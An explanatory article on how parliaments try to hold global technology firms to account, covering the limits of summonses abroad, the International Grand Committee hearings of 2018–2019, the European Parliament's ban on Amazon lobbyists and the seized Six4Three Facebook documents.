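# How national legislatures coordinate when they face the same global technology firms

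## Why can one legislature not hold a global technology firm to account alone?

Legislative oversight of a company means finding out how the company behaves and deciding whether the law should change. It is simplest when the company and the parliament are in the same country, which is rarely the case for the largest technology firms. Many of these firms run platforms, meaning online services such as Facebook, X or YouTube that carry content their users post, and a few people at headquarters decide how each service works in every country. For most of these firms, the home state, where the headquarters and top executives are, is the United States. A committee in Dublin or Ottawa usually meets a local policy manager who did not make the decisions it wants to ask about.

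Since 2018 legislatures and regulators have tried to make up for this by acting together. The best-known attempt is the International Grand Committee (IGC), a series of hearings in which one national parliamentary committee hosted members of other parliaments to question technology firms. It began in London in November 2018, with an empty chair for Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Privacy and online safety regulators have developed their own ways to work together. Parliaments now face a similar problem with frontier AI developers (the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models).

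### What a legislature can do to a company

A parliament's strongest tool is law, which it can use to ban a practice, set fines, or create a regulator with its own staff and powers. But lawmaking is slow and depends on information that the company often holds, which is why legislatures also have powers of inquiry.

Most inquiries begin with an invitation. If a witness declines, a committee may issue a summons (called a subpoena in the United States), which is a formal order to appear or to produce documents. The House of Commons of Canada's *Guide for Witnesses Appearing before House of Commons Committees* sets out this sequence for anyone a committee calls. A witness can decline an invitation without penalty, but ignoring a summons may be contempt of parliament, which is conduct that obstructs a legislature and that the legislature may declare and sometimes punish. Garvey (2017), in *Congress’s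 Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, writes that the purposes of contempt in the United States are to coerce compliance, punish the offender and remove the obstruction.

A committee can also publish its findings. A critical report is not binding, but it can embarrass a firm, give a regulator something to investigate or build support for a bill. The committee can publish without the firm's cooperation, although a report written without the firm's documents will tend to be less detailed.

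### Making a rule and making someone obey it

A state may make rules that cover a foreign firm, at least for what the firm does to people on the state's territory. But it can normally use its enforcement jurisdiction, the power to make people obey a rule or order, only on its own soil. A parliament can require a platform to remove certain material, and the country's courts can fine the platform's local subsidiary or seize money in a local bank, but the state cannot send an officer to California to bring back the chief executive.

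In 1825 the US chief justice, John Marshall, wrote of nations: "Each legislates for itself, but its legislation can operate on itself alone." Wright quotes the line in *Extraterritorial Congressional Oversight*, a study of how far the inquiries of the US Congress can reach. Marshall's statement is broader than modern practice, since American statutes on antitrust and computer fraud, among others, now rest on Congress's power to regulate foreign commerce, but the limit on enforcing laws abroad has lasted better.

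A legislature's summons has little force outside its own country. In February 2023 Hedy Fry, who was chairing a Canadian committee, asked its clerk whether the House of Commons could summon people from outside Canada. The clerk replied that a summons has "little to no effect" on anyone abroad, according to the transcript republished on openparliament.ca (2023). The House's procedure manual also limits committee powers to Canada, in a passage that appears in a committee transcript on the same site.

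Courts have some ways to get evidence from abroad that legislatures mostly lack. A court in one country can send a formal request, called a letter rogatory, asking a court in another to take evidence for it, and many states have signed treaties on mutual legal assistance. According to Wright, the relevant treaties generally exclude Congress, either expressly or by not mentioning it, and the American statutes that implement such requests refer to courts and tribunals. The standing rules of Congress do not authorise subpoenas abroad. Since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, Congress has authorised ten special committees to seek help from foreign courts. This authority did not secure that help, though Wright thinks it lent weight to less formal approaches.

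Wright had also run investigations as staff director of a House subcommittee. In one, into fuel contracts in Kyrgyzstan, witnesses abroad cooperated only after the subcommittee had served subpoenas on their holdings in the United States. In another, into military supply chains in Afghanistan, the staff had no such leverage and relied on persuasion, eventually meeting the contractors in a Dubai hotel. A legislature's leverage over a foreign firm therefore depends heavily on whether the firm has staff, money, or a business it does not want to lose in the legislature's territory.

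### What happens when a witness refuses

Even at home, a legislature's power to punish a reluctant witness is often weaker than it sounds. The comparison below covers five legislatures that have dealt repeatedly with technology firms.

| Legislature | What it can do to a witness who refuses | Does it work on someone abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | Issue a summons; declare a contempt and admonish the witness | No practical means of forcing attendance |
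| Canadian House of Commons | Issue a summons; declare a contempt; send a bailiff or, in theory, jail the witness | Not unless the person enters Canada |
| Irish Oireachtas (parliament) | Criticise a refused invitation in public; compel attendance if a committee first obtains special authority | No, though a firm's Irish office is within reach |
| US Congress | Issue a subpoena; seek prosecution for contempt or an order from a civil court | Generally no, but it can reach assets and executives in the United States |
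| European Parliament | Withdraw the access badges of a firm's lobbyists; it cannot force a private witness to attend | Yes, because the sanction concerns access to its own buildings |

British cases show that a legislature's formal power to summon witnesses can be hard to enforce. In 2011 Rupert and James Murdoch, whose company owned the newspaper at the centre of a phone-hacking scandal, at first refused to appear before a Commons committee. *Select Committees and Coercive Powers* describes the confusion that followed over what the House could do. Some years later, a committee investigating "fake news" invited Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign, to appear. When he declined, the committee used its formal power to summon him, as the Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* recounts, but he still did not come. The House admonished him, a rebuke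 that carries no fine or detention.

The Commons Privileges Committee proposed a remedy in 2021 and revised it the next year. Its draft bill would have made it a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, to ignore a summons from the Speaker without reasonable excuse, according to UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation*. Courts, not MPs, would have decided guilt. The government responded in October 2022 and the committee's inquiry closed in May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts*. The bill had not become law by then. The new offence would have been much less useful against a witness in California than one in London, because a British court cannot simply have someone in California arrested.

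Canada's House of Commons has similar powers because the country's constitution ties them to those of the British House of Commons, as the Canadian House's *Submission No 10* to an Australian parliament explains. When Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, stayed away from the IGC's hearing in Ottawa in May 2019, the Canadians issued an open-ended summons that would bind either of them if they entered the country. The Columbia Journalism Review judged the threat behind it mostly a formality, because a finding of contempt requires a vote of the House and jail is extremely rare. The summons did have one small effect, since neither executive could visit Canada without risking a confrontation.

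Penalties are heavier in the United States, but Congress needs help to impose them. The Congressional Research Service's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities* explains that the two main ways to enforce a congressional subpoena both rely on another branch of government. A conviction for contempt can bring a fine or jail, but it does not itself produce the documents. Congress does have an advantage over American firms that no other legislature has, because their executives live within its jurisdiction. Zuckerberg, for example, has testified before it. Other countries cannot count on Congress to use that advantage for them, because it answers to American voters and its committees have at times used their powers against foreign regulators.

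Distance is only part of the explanation. Meta, Facebook's owner, has a large office in Dublin, near Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas. Yet the Irish Examiner's *'Unacceptable and disappointing'* reported that Google, Meta, Twitter and Amazon all declined to discuss online fraud with the parliament's finance committee. In 2026 TikTok twice turned down the media committee, which wanted to question platforms about videos of dangerous driving after a crash that killed five teenagers. The chair, Alan Kelly, called this "a slap in the face to the Irish public". *Are social media firms fronting up to public scrutiny?* (Baker, 2026) reported that TikTok then attended on 23 September with Meta and Google. X had refused the same committee in January. Public criticism may have persuaded TikTok, but it evidently did not persuade X, and a committee that works by invitation has few other ways to apply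 pressure.

### The Amazon badges

The European Parliament tried a different kind of pressure on 27 February 2024, when it withdrew the long-term passes of Amazon's lobbyists. Its employment committee had wanted since 2021 to question the company about conditions in its European warehouses. Amazon declined hearings in May 2021 and January 2024, and a visit to warehouses in Germany and Poland planned for December 2023 never took place. The Parliament then withdrew the passes at the committee's request, citing its rules of procedure, as the committee's chair announced in the European Parliament's *14 long-term access badges for representatives of Amazon revoked*. The Good Lobby's *Amazon lobbyists banned from the European Parliament* (2024) lists this as only the second such ban, after one on the agrochemical company Monsanto in 2017.

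The Parliament can impose this sanction without a foreign court, extradition or proof of an offence. It controls access to its own buildings, so it makes no difference whether Amazon's executives live in Seattle or Brussels.

The ban also placed a fairly light burden on Amazon. The company told Computer Weekly that its lobbyists could still enter as signed-in visitors. Kroet (2025), in *EU Parliament ban doesn’t impact Amazon’s meetings with lawmakers*, used data from the campaign group Transparency International to count 66 meetings between Amazon and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in the year to June 2025. The records place 19 of them in the Parliament itself, although some of those may have been online or with outside consultants. The true total could be higher, because 90 of the 720 MEPs declared no meetings with lobbyists.

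The committee made a hearing in June 2025 a condition of restoring Amazon's access, but the two sides disagreed about who should speak. Amazon offered two vice-presidents and said it was "perplexed" at their exclusion, but MEPs wanted someone more senior and kept the ban in place, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon's European Parliament lobbying ban extended*. They also rejected Amazon's offer of a closed-door meeting in Washington with the Parliament's president. Amazon took part in a public hearing on 28 January 2026, and in March the Parliament began to restore its lobbyists' badges on condition that a warehouse visit went ahead, as Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026) reported.

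Amazon regained access in May, and seven MEPs toured three warehouses in late October. Their report recorded a stark gap between managers' and workers' accounts and said the evidence would inform coming EU labour law, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026). Andersson, the MEP who led the visit, complained in *Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?* (2026) that managers had dismissed allegations of worker surveillance as a misunderstanding. The sequence suggests that Amazon valued the badges enough to send witnesses, some 23 months after losing them. Getting the company to explain how its systems track workers was harder than getting it to attend.

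### Three forms of coordination

Legislatures that do not coordinate tend to question the same firms one after another. Google and Meta appeared before an Indian parliamentary panel on 3 August 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *Google, Meta Representatives Appear Before Parliamentary IT Panel* (2026) reported, and before the Irish media committee seven weeks later. By then a British committee had invited both, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, to an October session on AI security, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). Each parliament had its own concerns, but a firm that meets them separately can prepare for each one separately, and no committee can follow up on an answer given to another.

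The most visible response is the joint hearing, in which members of several parliaments question the same witness together, as in the IGC. The hearing's legal force comes entirely from the host legislature, so a Canadian summons is not valid in California even if ten foreign members attend. The foreign members can add publicity, shared knowledge and the prospect that several countries will legislate based on the same answers.

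Inter-parliamentary bodies are permanent organisations of parliaments or their members, such as the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). Because they have secretariats and meet regularly, they can keep working on a subject after the politicians who first took it up have left office. They can adopt resolutions and circulate model laws, but they cannot summon a company.

Regulators who cooperate across borders apply existing law. A privacy authority can often demand documents and impose fines under its own statute. In a joint investigation, regulators from two or more countries work together, each under its own law. They may also need an information gateway, a legal provision that lets a regulator share confidential material with a foreign counterpart. Regulators have firmer powers than a visiting group of parliamentarians when they investigate whether a firm broke the rules, but their remit is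 narrower than that of a legislature, which can consider whether the rules are any good.

### Why legislatures find it hard to work together

Elections interrupt parliamentary inquiries. The Commons inquiry into its own powers stalled when Britain held an early election in 2017. The chair who announced the Amazon ban in early 2024 had to leave it to the next European Parliament to see whether Amazon would cooperate. A joint project among a dozen parliaments has to work around a dozen electoral calendars, and a new majority in any one parliament may give its seat on the project to someone with no interest in the subject.

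Party control can divide a legislature even between elections. Wright argues that a foreign company will take Congress more seriously if both parties support a request, and that a company resisting the request can exploit a split between them. He cites a 2017 case in which Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee travelled to London to look for a former British intelligence officer without telling their Democratic colleagues. Members of different parliaments have even less reason to act together, since they answer to different voters.

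Rules on evidence also differ. One committee may be able to compel documents while its partner can only ask for them. When Congress hears from foreign government officials, it traditionally drops the oath and calls the event a briefing, out of respect for the other country's sovereignty. Parliaments that want to build on each other's evidence have to settle who may order it, whether the witness is under oath, and what they may share or publish.

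Legislatures also mostly do not conduct foreign policy, which is the job of governments. Members of a parliament can travel, talk to foreign colleagues and invite them to hearings, but they cannot usually conclude a treaty that would make their summonses enforceable abroad. Wright proposes including legislatures in mutual legal assistance treaties. For the United States, the president's diplomats would have to negotiate new powers for Congress, and foreign governments would have to agree that American politicians may ask their courts for help.

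## How did the International Grand Committee begin, and how did its hearings work?

The International Grand Committee grew out of inquiries by committees of the British and Canadian Houses of Commons into a scandal that newspapers reported in March 2018. Jason Kint, who led an American publishers' association, later told Canadian MPs that a firm called GSR had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users under the guise of research. GSR sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which used it to target voters, including in the 2016 US election (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2019).

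Damian Collins chaired the British committee on digital, culture, media and sport, and Bob Zimmer chaired the Canadian committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. In *The Inception of an International Grand Committee*, Savoie and Thibodeau trace the joint hearings to the information that the two committees exchanged during their studies. Both writers had worked for the Canadian committee as analysts.

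Zimmer told the Ottawa session in May 2019 that the idea came up in a Washington pub, during a summit he attended with his Liberal vice-chair, Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, and two British MPs, Collins and Ian Lucas. The four came from the governing party and the main opposition in each country, so neither committee was likely to drop the project for being one party's idea.

### The invitation to Zuckerberg

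On 31 October 2018 the two chairs wrote jointly to Mark Zuckerberg. Each committee had spent a year seeking a Facebook executive senior enough to explain what had gone wrong, and each had received someone more junior. Yet Zuckerberg had accepted invitations from the US Congress and the European Parliament. In *‘International grand committee’ hearing*, Collins and Zimmer (2018) conceded that he could not appear before every parliament, but argued that users in other countries still needed "a line of accountability" to him. They proposed that several parliaments question him together at a single hearing in London on 27 November.

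This was a shrewd way to put the request, because a chief executive can reasonably say he has no time for dozens of separate hearings, and the two chairs were offering to replace many of them with one. They asked for a reply within a week and said both committees planned to publish final reports by the end of the year.

Facebook replied that Zuckerberg was "not able to be in London". By 7 November the parliaments of Ireland, Australia and Argentina had also joined, and *Naughton to Represent Ireland at International Grand Committee at Westminster* (Naughton, 2018) put the number of users in the five countries at 170 million. Hildegarde Naughton, who chaired the Irish parliament's communications committee, later hosted the third session. Brazil, Singapore and Latvia joined next, and on 16 November members from the eight parliaments wrote again and offered Zuckerberg a video link, according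 to UK Parliament's *Brazil, Singapore and Latvia join 5 other Parliaments* (2018).

Facebook turned down the second invitation too, saying that Zuckerberg was "not able to accept the invitation", according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentarians from across the world to question Richard Allan of Facebook* (2018). Travel was evidently not the obstacle, since he could have given evidence from his office in California. Facebook offered Richard Allan, its vice president of policy solutions and a member of the House of Lords. The British committee accepted him but maintained that Zuckerberg was the right witness.

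### The procedure

The IGC had no legal existence of its own. Each session was legally an ordinary meeting of one national committee that had invited foreign politicians to sit with it.

The host committee first made the session part of its own work. The London hearing was part of the British committee's existing inquiry into disinformation. In Ottawa, the Canadian committee adopted a motion on 29 January 2019 to study "big data, privacy and democracy", and numbered the main hearing as its 153rd meeting of that parliament. The host's chair then invited witnesses and members of other legislatures. Many of the guests chaired or sat on a committee with a related remit, but this was not a fixed rule. Singapore's members in Ottawa and Dublin also held junior government posts, so some of the questions asked on behalf of legislatures came from members of an executive.

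The host's rules applied to everyone at the hearing. According to the Houses of the Oireachtas transcript of one Dublin session, Naughton opened by telling witnesses that Ireland's Defamation Act gave them absolute privilege, which meant that nobody could sue them for defamation over their evidence. Witnesses who continued after the committee told them to stop would have only qualified privilege, which is weaker. She also asked them to follow Irish parliamentary practice and, where possible, to avoid criticising anyone by name. This was difficult because the hearing was about a handful of companies, and within minutes Marc Rotenberg, an American privacy campaigner, had called Facebook's views on political advertising "reckless and irresponsible".

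Each witness had five minutes for an opening statement, and Naughton tapped her glass after four. Questioning then went country by country, starting with Australia. Naughton's announcement, *Congressman David N. Cicilline to attend the International Grand Committee* (2019), described the American congressman as an "ex officio member", a status that would let him question witnesses.

Only the host committee could summon someone to a hearing. The Canadian committee summoned Zuckerberg in 2019, and Collins, as a guest, could only support the summons in public. A guest who wanted to compel someone had to persuade his or her own committee at home. According to WCBI's *U.S. lawmaker joins international Facebook investigation*, Collins said in early 2019 that Britain would serve Zuckerberg with a summons if he visited, and could start contempt proceedings if he refused it.

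The London and Dublin meetings each produced a declaration of principles. The politicians signed as members of their parliaments, but the declarations did not legally bind any parliament.

The IPU, by contrast, is a standing body and much larger, with 179 member parliaments in 2019. Rogier Huizenga, who managed its human rights programme, told the Dublin hearing that such a broad membership made agreement hard. Members disagreed over the limits of free expression and over campaign financing, and many lacked technical knowledge, according to the Houses of the Oireachtas transcript. He saw merit in starting discussions among "like-minded" parliaments and widening them later. He also doubted that senior technology executives would appear before parliaments far from the West.

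The IGC could therefore move faster than the IPU and, by working through a national committee, take formal evidence from companies. Its weakness was that each session needed a new host willing to organise and pay for it. The three sessions also drew rather different groups of parliaments.

| Session | Parliaments represented | Companies that sent witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| London, 27 November 2018 | UK (host), Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Ireland, Latvia, Singapore | Facebook |
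| Ottawa, 27–29 May 2019 | Canada (host), Costa Rica, Ecuador, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Morocco, Saint Lucia, Singapore, UK | Facebook, Google, Twitter, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla |
| Dublin, 7 November 2019 | Ireland (host), Australia, Estonia, Finland, Georgia, Singapore, UK, US | Facebook, YouTube, Twitter |

### London, November 2018

The British committee announced 24 participants from nine parliaments, made up of 13 visitors and 11 hosts. Since the letter of 16 November, Australia had dropped out and Belgium and France had joined. Allan gave evidence from 11.30 am beside an empty chair for Zuckerberg. The afternoon programme included the technologist Ashkan Soltani and Elizabeth Denham, the UK's information commissioner, whose office had been investigating the use of personal data in political campaigns.

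Charlie Angus, a Canadian member, opened the questioning. He said the committee was "deeply disappointed" that Zuckerberg had ignored a "summons from so many different nations", according to Mayhew (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg empty chaired at first grand committee on ‘fake news’*. The parliaments had only invited Zuckerberg, so he broke no order by staying away. Allan took responsibility for the decision to send him instead.

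The British MP Clive Efford then asked Allan to explain "platform simplification", a term for an internal Facebook system that decided which apps received special treatment. Allan did not recognise the term. Efford replied that Facebook evidently made such decisions above Allan's level, and that the committee therefore needed Zuckerberg. Efford could press the point partly because the British committee had just obtained internal Facebook documents from the app developer Six4Three.

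Guests also raised issues from their own countries. Naughton asked why Facebook had stopped taking advertisements about Ireland's abortion referendum earlier that year. Allan said that an Irish transparency group had alerted the company to heavy spending from outside the country, and that Facebook had blocked foreign advertisements to respect the spirit of Irish election law. He accepted that Facebook needed regulation and asked for clear rules on elections.

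Between the sessions, representatives of all nine parliaments signed a declaration on the law governing the internet. Most of its five principles were general, such as that internet law "must derive from globally agreed principles" and that large technology firms should accept responsibility for their power. The most specific was that social media companies should be liable if they disobeyed a court or regulator's order to remove harmful and misleading content. The last principle, a direct response to the empty chair, was that technology companies should make themselves "fully answerable to national legislatures".

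### Ottawa, May 2019

For the second session, the Canadian hosts went from inviting witnesses to summoning them. The committee had taken two briefings from the House's law clerk on its power to do so, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *LIAI Committee Report*. It then voted unanimously to summon Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, to appear on 28 May. Bob Zimmer sent the summons to both executives and to Facebook's Canadian company, according to his *Committee Summons Facebook’s Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg to Appear*. He said they had a duty to answer to lawmakers representing more than 372 million people.

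The session opened on the evening of 27 May with short talks and no questions. The speakers included the scholar Shoshana Zuboff; the journalist Maria Ressa, who joined by teleconference; and Jim Balsillie, who chaired a Canadian research institute on international governance. Balsillie proposed that the countries in the room create a "digital stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board that governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Some delegates were still travelling because of delayed flights, and Zimmer said that elections had kept others away.

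Angus asked whether Facebook had replied to the summons. He had seen reports that the company was telling journalists its two leaders would not come. Zimmer answered that neither he nor the clerk had heard anything official, and that places would be ready for the two leaders in the morning.

Facebook instead sent Kevin Chan and Neil Potts, both listed in the official record as global policy directors. They sat with two witnesses each from Google and Twitter. In response, Angus proposed a motion, and the Canadian committee agreed to it. The motion, recorded in the House of Commons of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2019), directed the chair to serve a formal summons on Zuckerberg, Sandberg or both "should they arrive in Canada for any purpose". Whoever received it would have to appear at the committee's next meeting. If the House was not sitting, the chair was to call a special meeting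 as soon as practicable to take their evidence.

The earlier summons had set a date, and neither executive had appeared on that date by the time the committee voted on a new motion. Because the committee could not enforce a summons outside Canada, the new motion set no date and would apply when either of them entered the country. Angus said that it would apply if they came "for a tech conference or to go fishing". Chan and Potts watched the vote. The order may not have lasted long, because a Canadian committee's orders normally lapse when Parliament is dissolved for an election, and the country voted that October.

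On the third day the members heard from Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, about data security and consumer protection. Dublin was to host the next session in November, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy Concludes Three Days* (2019).

Sources differ on how many countries were represented in Ottawa. On the first evening, Zimmer read out 12, including Canada and Chile. The minutes of the main hearing the next morning list members from ten visiting parliaments, but not Chile's, which makes 11 countries including Canada. A later Canadian report gives nine visiting countries, but the minutes are more reliable because they name each person.

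### Dublin, November 2019

Ireland was an obvious place for the third session, because Facebook, Google and Twitter all had their European headquarters in Dublin. The session was the first to include a member of the US Congress, David Cicilline, who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee. The subcommittee was then investigating Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple. Congress was the only legislature that could readily compel Zuckerberg to testify, but Cicilline attended the Dublin session as a guest and had no such power there.

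Sources disagree about how many parliaments took part. Two weeks beforehand, the Houses of the Oireachtas announced visitors from ten countries in *International Grand Committee on Disinformation and ‘Fake News’ Dublin, Ireland* (2019). By the eve of the hearing, France and Sweden were no longer on the list, and the Houses of the Oireachtas (2019) expected nine countries, including Ireland. Argentina then sent its apologies. In the opening roll call, recorded in the Houses of the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on Communications, Climate Action and Environment debate* (2019), nine politicians from seven visiting parliaments introduced themselves, which brought the total to eight parliaments with Ireland's.

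The figure of 12 seems to be the IGC's overall membership. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, whose programme director gave evidence, uses it that way. The Irish Times' *Zuckerberg should be legally compelled to answer on fake news* refers to a committee of 12 parliaments and to members from nine countries at the hearing.

Elections also kept the founders away. Collins, Lucas and their colleague Jo Stevens were campaigning in Britain, and Zimmer was absent because of the Canadian election. Erskine-Smith was absent too, so none of the four politicians from the Washington pub attended. Canada had no representative, and Britain's representative was Lord Puttnam, a member of the unelected House of Lords.

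The day had five sessions, on the evidence of harm, the industry's view, existing regulation, international collaboration and, finally, the members' deliberations. Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist who had exposed Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, said Zuckerberg had shown contempt for the members. She called on the IGC to subpoena him, although it had no power to do so.

Facebook sent Monika Bickert, its vice president of content policy, from its California headquarters. She told the members that the company should not be the "truth police for the entire world", according to the Irish Examiner's *Facebook not the 'truth police for the entire world', official says*. YouTube and Twitter also sent witnesses, according to the agenda on the Houses of the Oireachtas video page, *Joint Committee on Communications, Climate Action and Environment* (2019).

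The sessions had some continuity despite changes in membership. In Ottawa, the Canadian MP Peter Kent had raised the concern that platforms might leave countries whose rules differed from those elsewhere. Cicilline returned to this concern and asked Huizenga how parliaments could prevent it. Huizenga thought countries could agree on some norms, but he did not expect a unified approach soon. Milton Dick, an Australian member, was wary of one system for everyone because he thought rules that suited Australia would not work in China or Vietnam. Lorna Woods, a British law professor, suggested that countries agree on how platforms should assess and reduce risks in their design, but leave decisions about particular kinds of speech to each country.

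The day's closing declaration was longer than London's and in one respect more cautious. Its text, in the Houses of the Oireachtas' *International Grand Committee meets in Dublin and agrees principles* (2019), again called on technology companies to answer to national legislatures, and it rejected self-regulation as insufficient. But it dropped London's demand that companies be liable for content they failed to remove, and it gave more weight to free speech. Having an American signatory may help explain the change, since US law protects some speech that many other democracies restrict.

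The members went further on political advertising than they had in London. They called for full transparency about who paid for online political advertisements, how much they spent and how they chose their targets. Naughton said that every signatory had agreed to support or introduce a law on this at home, so voters and journalists could later check whether they had done so. Seven countries signed. Georgia's member attended, but the Irish announcement does not list Georgia among the signatories.

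### How the series ended

The Dublin signatories wanted the IGC's work to continue, and further meetings were reportedly to follow in Washington and Brussels, but there appears to be no public record of a parliamentary hearing in either city. A series of forums did follow at George Washington University. The university's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics held its *Forum on Social Media Disinformation and Election Interference* on 29 June 2020 "in cooperation with" IGC members. It was the second in the series, after one on false news about COVID-19, according to GW Today's *Social Media Disinformation Discredits Democratic Elections*.

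The speakers in June included Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, and members of the Canadian, South African and European parliaments. The university described them as witnesses, but it could not summon anyone, and neither panel included a representative of a technology company. The IGC's name was still in use, but the arrangement that gave its hearings their legal standing was not. Dublin therefore seems to have been the last session that a national parliament hosted.

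Nobody seems to have announced or explained the end of the hearings. One likely cause is the pandemic, which made international travel very difficult from early 2020. Another is the founders' departure from their roles. Collins stopped chairing the British committee in 2019, according to a conference biography, *Damian Collins*. Naughton, who appears to have been the only politician to take part in all three sessions, later became a minister. Of the 20 parliaments that attended at least one session, only those of Britain, Ireland and Singapore attended all three.

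The IGC had no permanent secretariat to continue its work through these changes. The Dublin declaration called for a "dedicated international space" to coordinate internet regulation, and its signatories promised to work with governments and international organisations to create one, but they named no host and set no budget or date.

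## What did the joint hearings obtain from the firms?

The International Grand Committee never questioned a Facebook executive as senior as Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, whom the British committee had questioned alone in April 2018, seven months before the London session. The joint sessions heard from two vice presidents, Richard Allan in London and Monika Bickert in Dublin, and from two policy directors in Ottawa. It is harder to judge whether the hearings produced documents, promises or changes in law, because regulators, journalists and governments were pursuing the same firms at the same time.

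### Who came and who stayed away

Mark Zuckerberg declined the IGC's request to answer questions in November 2018, although he had already testified before the US Congress and the European Parliament (Morris, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg Declines Request From U.K, Canadian Officials to Answer Questions*). The British committee had been writing to him since October 2017. The inquiry's publications page, UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, lists five letters to him, the last from the IGC's members. Other Facebook staff wrote the replies.

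Legal compulsion explains only part of the difference. Zuckerberg appeared before Congress, which could have subpoenaed him, but also before the European Parliament, which could not. Both bodies help make law for a very large market. The nine delegations in London represented 447 million people, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), the British inquiry's final report. That was not far short of the EU's population, but the delegations could not pass a law together.

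Timing probably also mattered. Zuckerberg went to Congress within weeks of the Cambridge Analytica revelations, when Facebook's users were angry and he needed to be seen apologising, but by November he had less to gain. Facebook also said it was "not possible" for him to appear before every parliament that asked. Accepting one improvised group's invitation would have made the next harder to refuse.

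The Canadian hosts also invited the chief executives of Google, Apple, Amazon, Twitter and Snap to Ottawa, but none of them came, according to *Breaking down the Facebook, Google and Twitter testimony* (Hemmadi, 2019). Bob Zimmer, the Canadian chair, pointed out that neither of Facebook's two witnesses appeared on a published chart of the 35 most senior people in its policy team.

Even so, Allan gave the London hearing valuable information about Facebook's handling of private data. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Facebook of letting outside apps reach data that users had marked as private. Facebook settled by agreeing to obtain users' consent before sharing their data with third parties. Allan said that Zuckerberg and "all of us" knew that developers still had access to such data after the settlement. He argued that Facebook's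 privacy controls had amounted to consent until the company tightened its rules in 2014.

Ashkan Soltani, who had worked on the FTC's investigation, testified later that day and contradicted Allan's account of those controls. The British committee treated the admission about Zuckerberg as new, and wrote that people might well call the company's conduct deceit. The admission is probably the clearest information that a joint hearing obtained from a firm.

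The committee was much less satisfied with Facebook's other answers. It complained that the company sent witnesses who had not prepared for crucial questions, then sent follow-up letters that left many of those questions unanswered. It had "no doubt that this strategy was deliberate", although it inferred this from a pattern of poor answers.

### The Six4Three documents

The most revealing material came from a lawsuit. Six4Three, a small American company, made an app that let people search their friends' photos for swimsuit pictures. It sued Facebook in 2015, after Facebook cut off developers' access to data about users' friends. Six4Three's lawyers got internal Facebook emails through discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. A court in San Mateo, California, ordered the emails kept under seal, according to CNN's *Internal documents Facebook has fought to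 keep private obtained by UK Parliament*.

Ted Kramer, a co-founder of Six4Three, met the journalist Carole Cadwalladr in May and August 2018. A court filing from his side, quoted in Techdirt's *Exec Who Had Sealed US Court Docs Seized By UK Parliament*, gives his version of what followed. Cadwalladr repeatedly asked for documents, and he told her he could not release them without the court's order or Facebook's consent. Damian Collins, the British chair, and his staff then asked for them by email, and Kramer refused again.

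On 17 November Kramer told Cadwalladr that he was about to visit London on business and sent her his hotel's address. When he arrived two days later, he found an email from Collins's committee ordering him to produce the documents by 5 pm the next day. Techdirt took the filing as a strong hint that Cadwalladr had tipped off the committee. She and the *Guardian* declined to comment.

Kramer did not comply at first, and on 21 November the committee published a special report about this. After Collins's request, the California judge had also prohibited passing on unredacted copies, so Kramer could not obey one country's order without breaking the other's.

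Accounts of the handover differ slightly. Fortune (2018) reported that the serjeant-at-arms, the Commons official in charge of security, went to the hotel and escorted Kramer to Parliament, where he faced threats of fines and imprisonment. The court filing, as BuzzFeed News reported it, describes Kramer as "shaken" by a third order and worried he might not be able to leave the country. He went to see Collins without consulting his lawyers. During a meeting that seems to have lasted more than two hours, he "panicked", took out a USB drive and copied the files from his laptop.

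He had the files with him only by accident. His lawyers had removed them from a shared online folder, but the folder's software had already saved copies on his computer.

Fortune's *Six4Three Exec Ordered to Surrender Laptop After Facebook Leak* (2018) reported that the California judge, V. Raymond Swope, called Kramer's conduct "unconscionable" and ordered him to surrender the laptop to a forensic expert. Facebook disputed that anyone had forced him. MLex's *Facebook's pursuit of app developer who leaked company documents continues* reported that Facebook later told the court Kramer and his lawyers had been approaching lawmakers, regulators and journalists to get the papers unsealed. Both accounts may be partly true, since Kramer could have wanted the emails made public and still have been frightened into handing them over.

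The threat of prison was weaker than it must have sounded to Kramer. The same committee had failed to make Dominic Cummings appear that year, and The Herald reported Collins saying afterwards that Parliament's powers had been "tested to their limits and found wanting". But unlike Cummings, a political insider in his own country, Kramer was a foreign visitor who had the papers with him and wanted to catch his flight.

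Kramer had refused Collins's requests by email, but he complied within days of arriving in Britain. The method depended on his being in London, so it would be hard to repeat. Any competent lawyer would now advise a client in his position not to travel with sealed papers. The British committee issued the order alone, without relying on international cooperation, eight days before the IGC met, though the foreign members benefited from the documents at the hearing.

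The committee published about 250 pages on 5 December 2018 and more with its final report in February 2019. The emails concerned how Facebook traded access to users' data between 2012 and 2015. When Facebook stopped most apps from collecting data about users' friends, it "whitelisted" some companies, including Airbnb, Lyft and Netflix, which kept fuller access. Staff were managing 5,200 whitelisted apps by November 2013. In a September 2013 email, one employee proposed telling apps that they had to spend $250,000 a year on Facebook's mobile advertising to keep their access to data.

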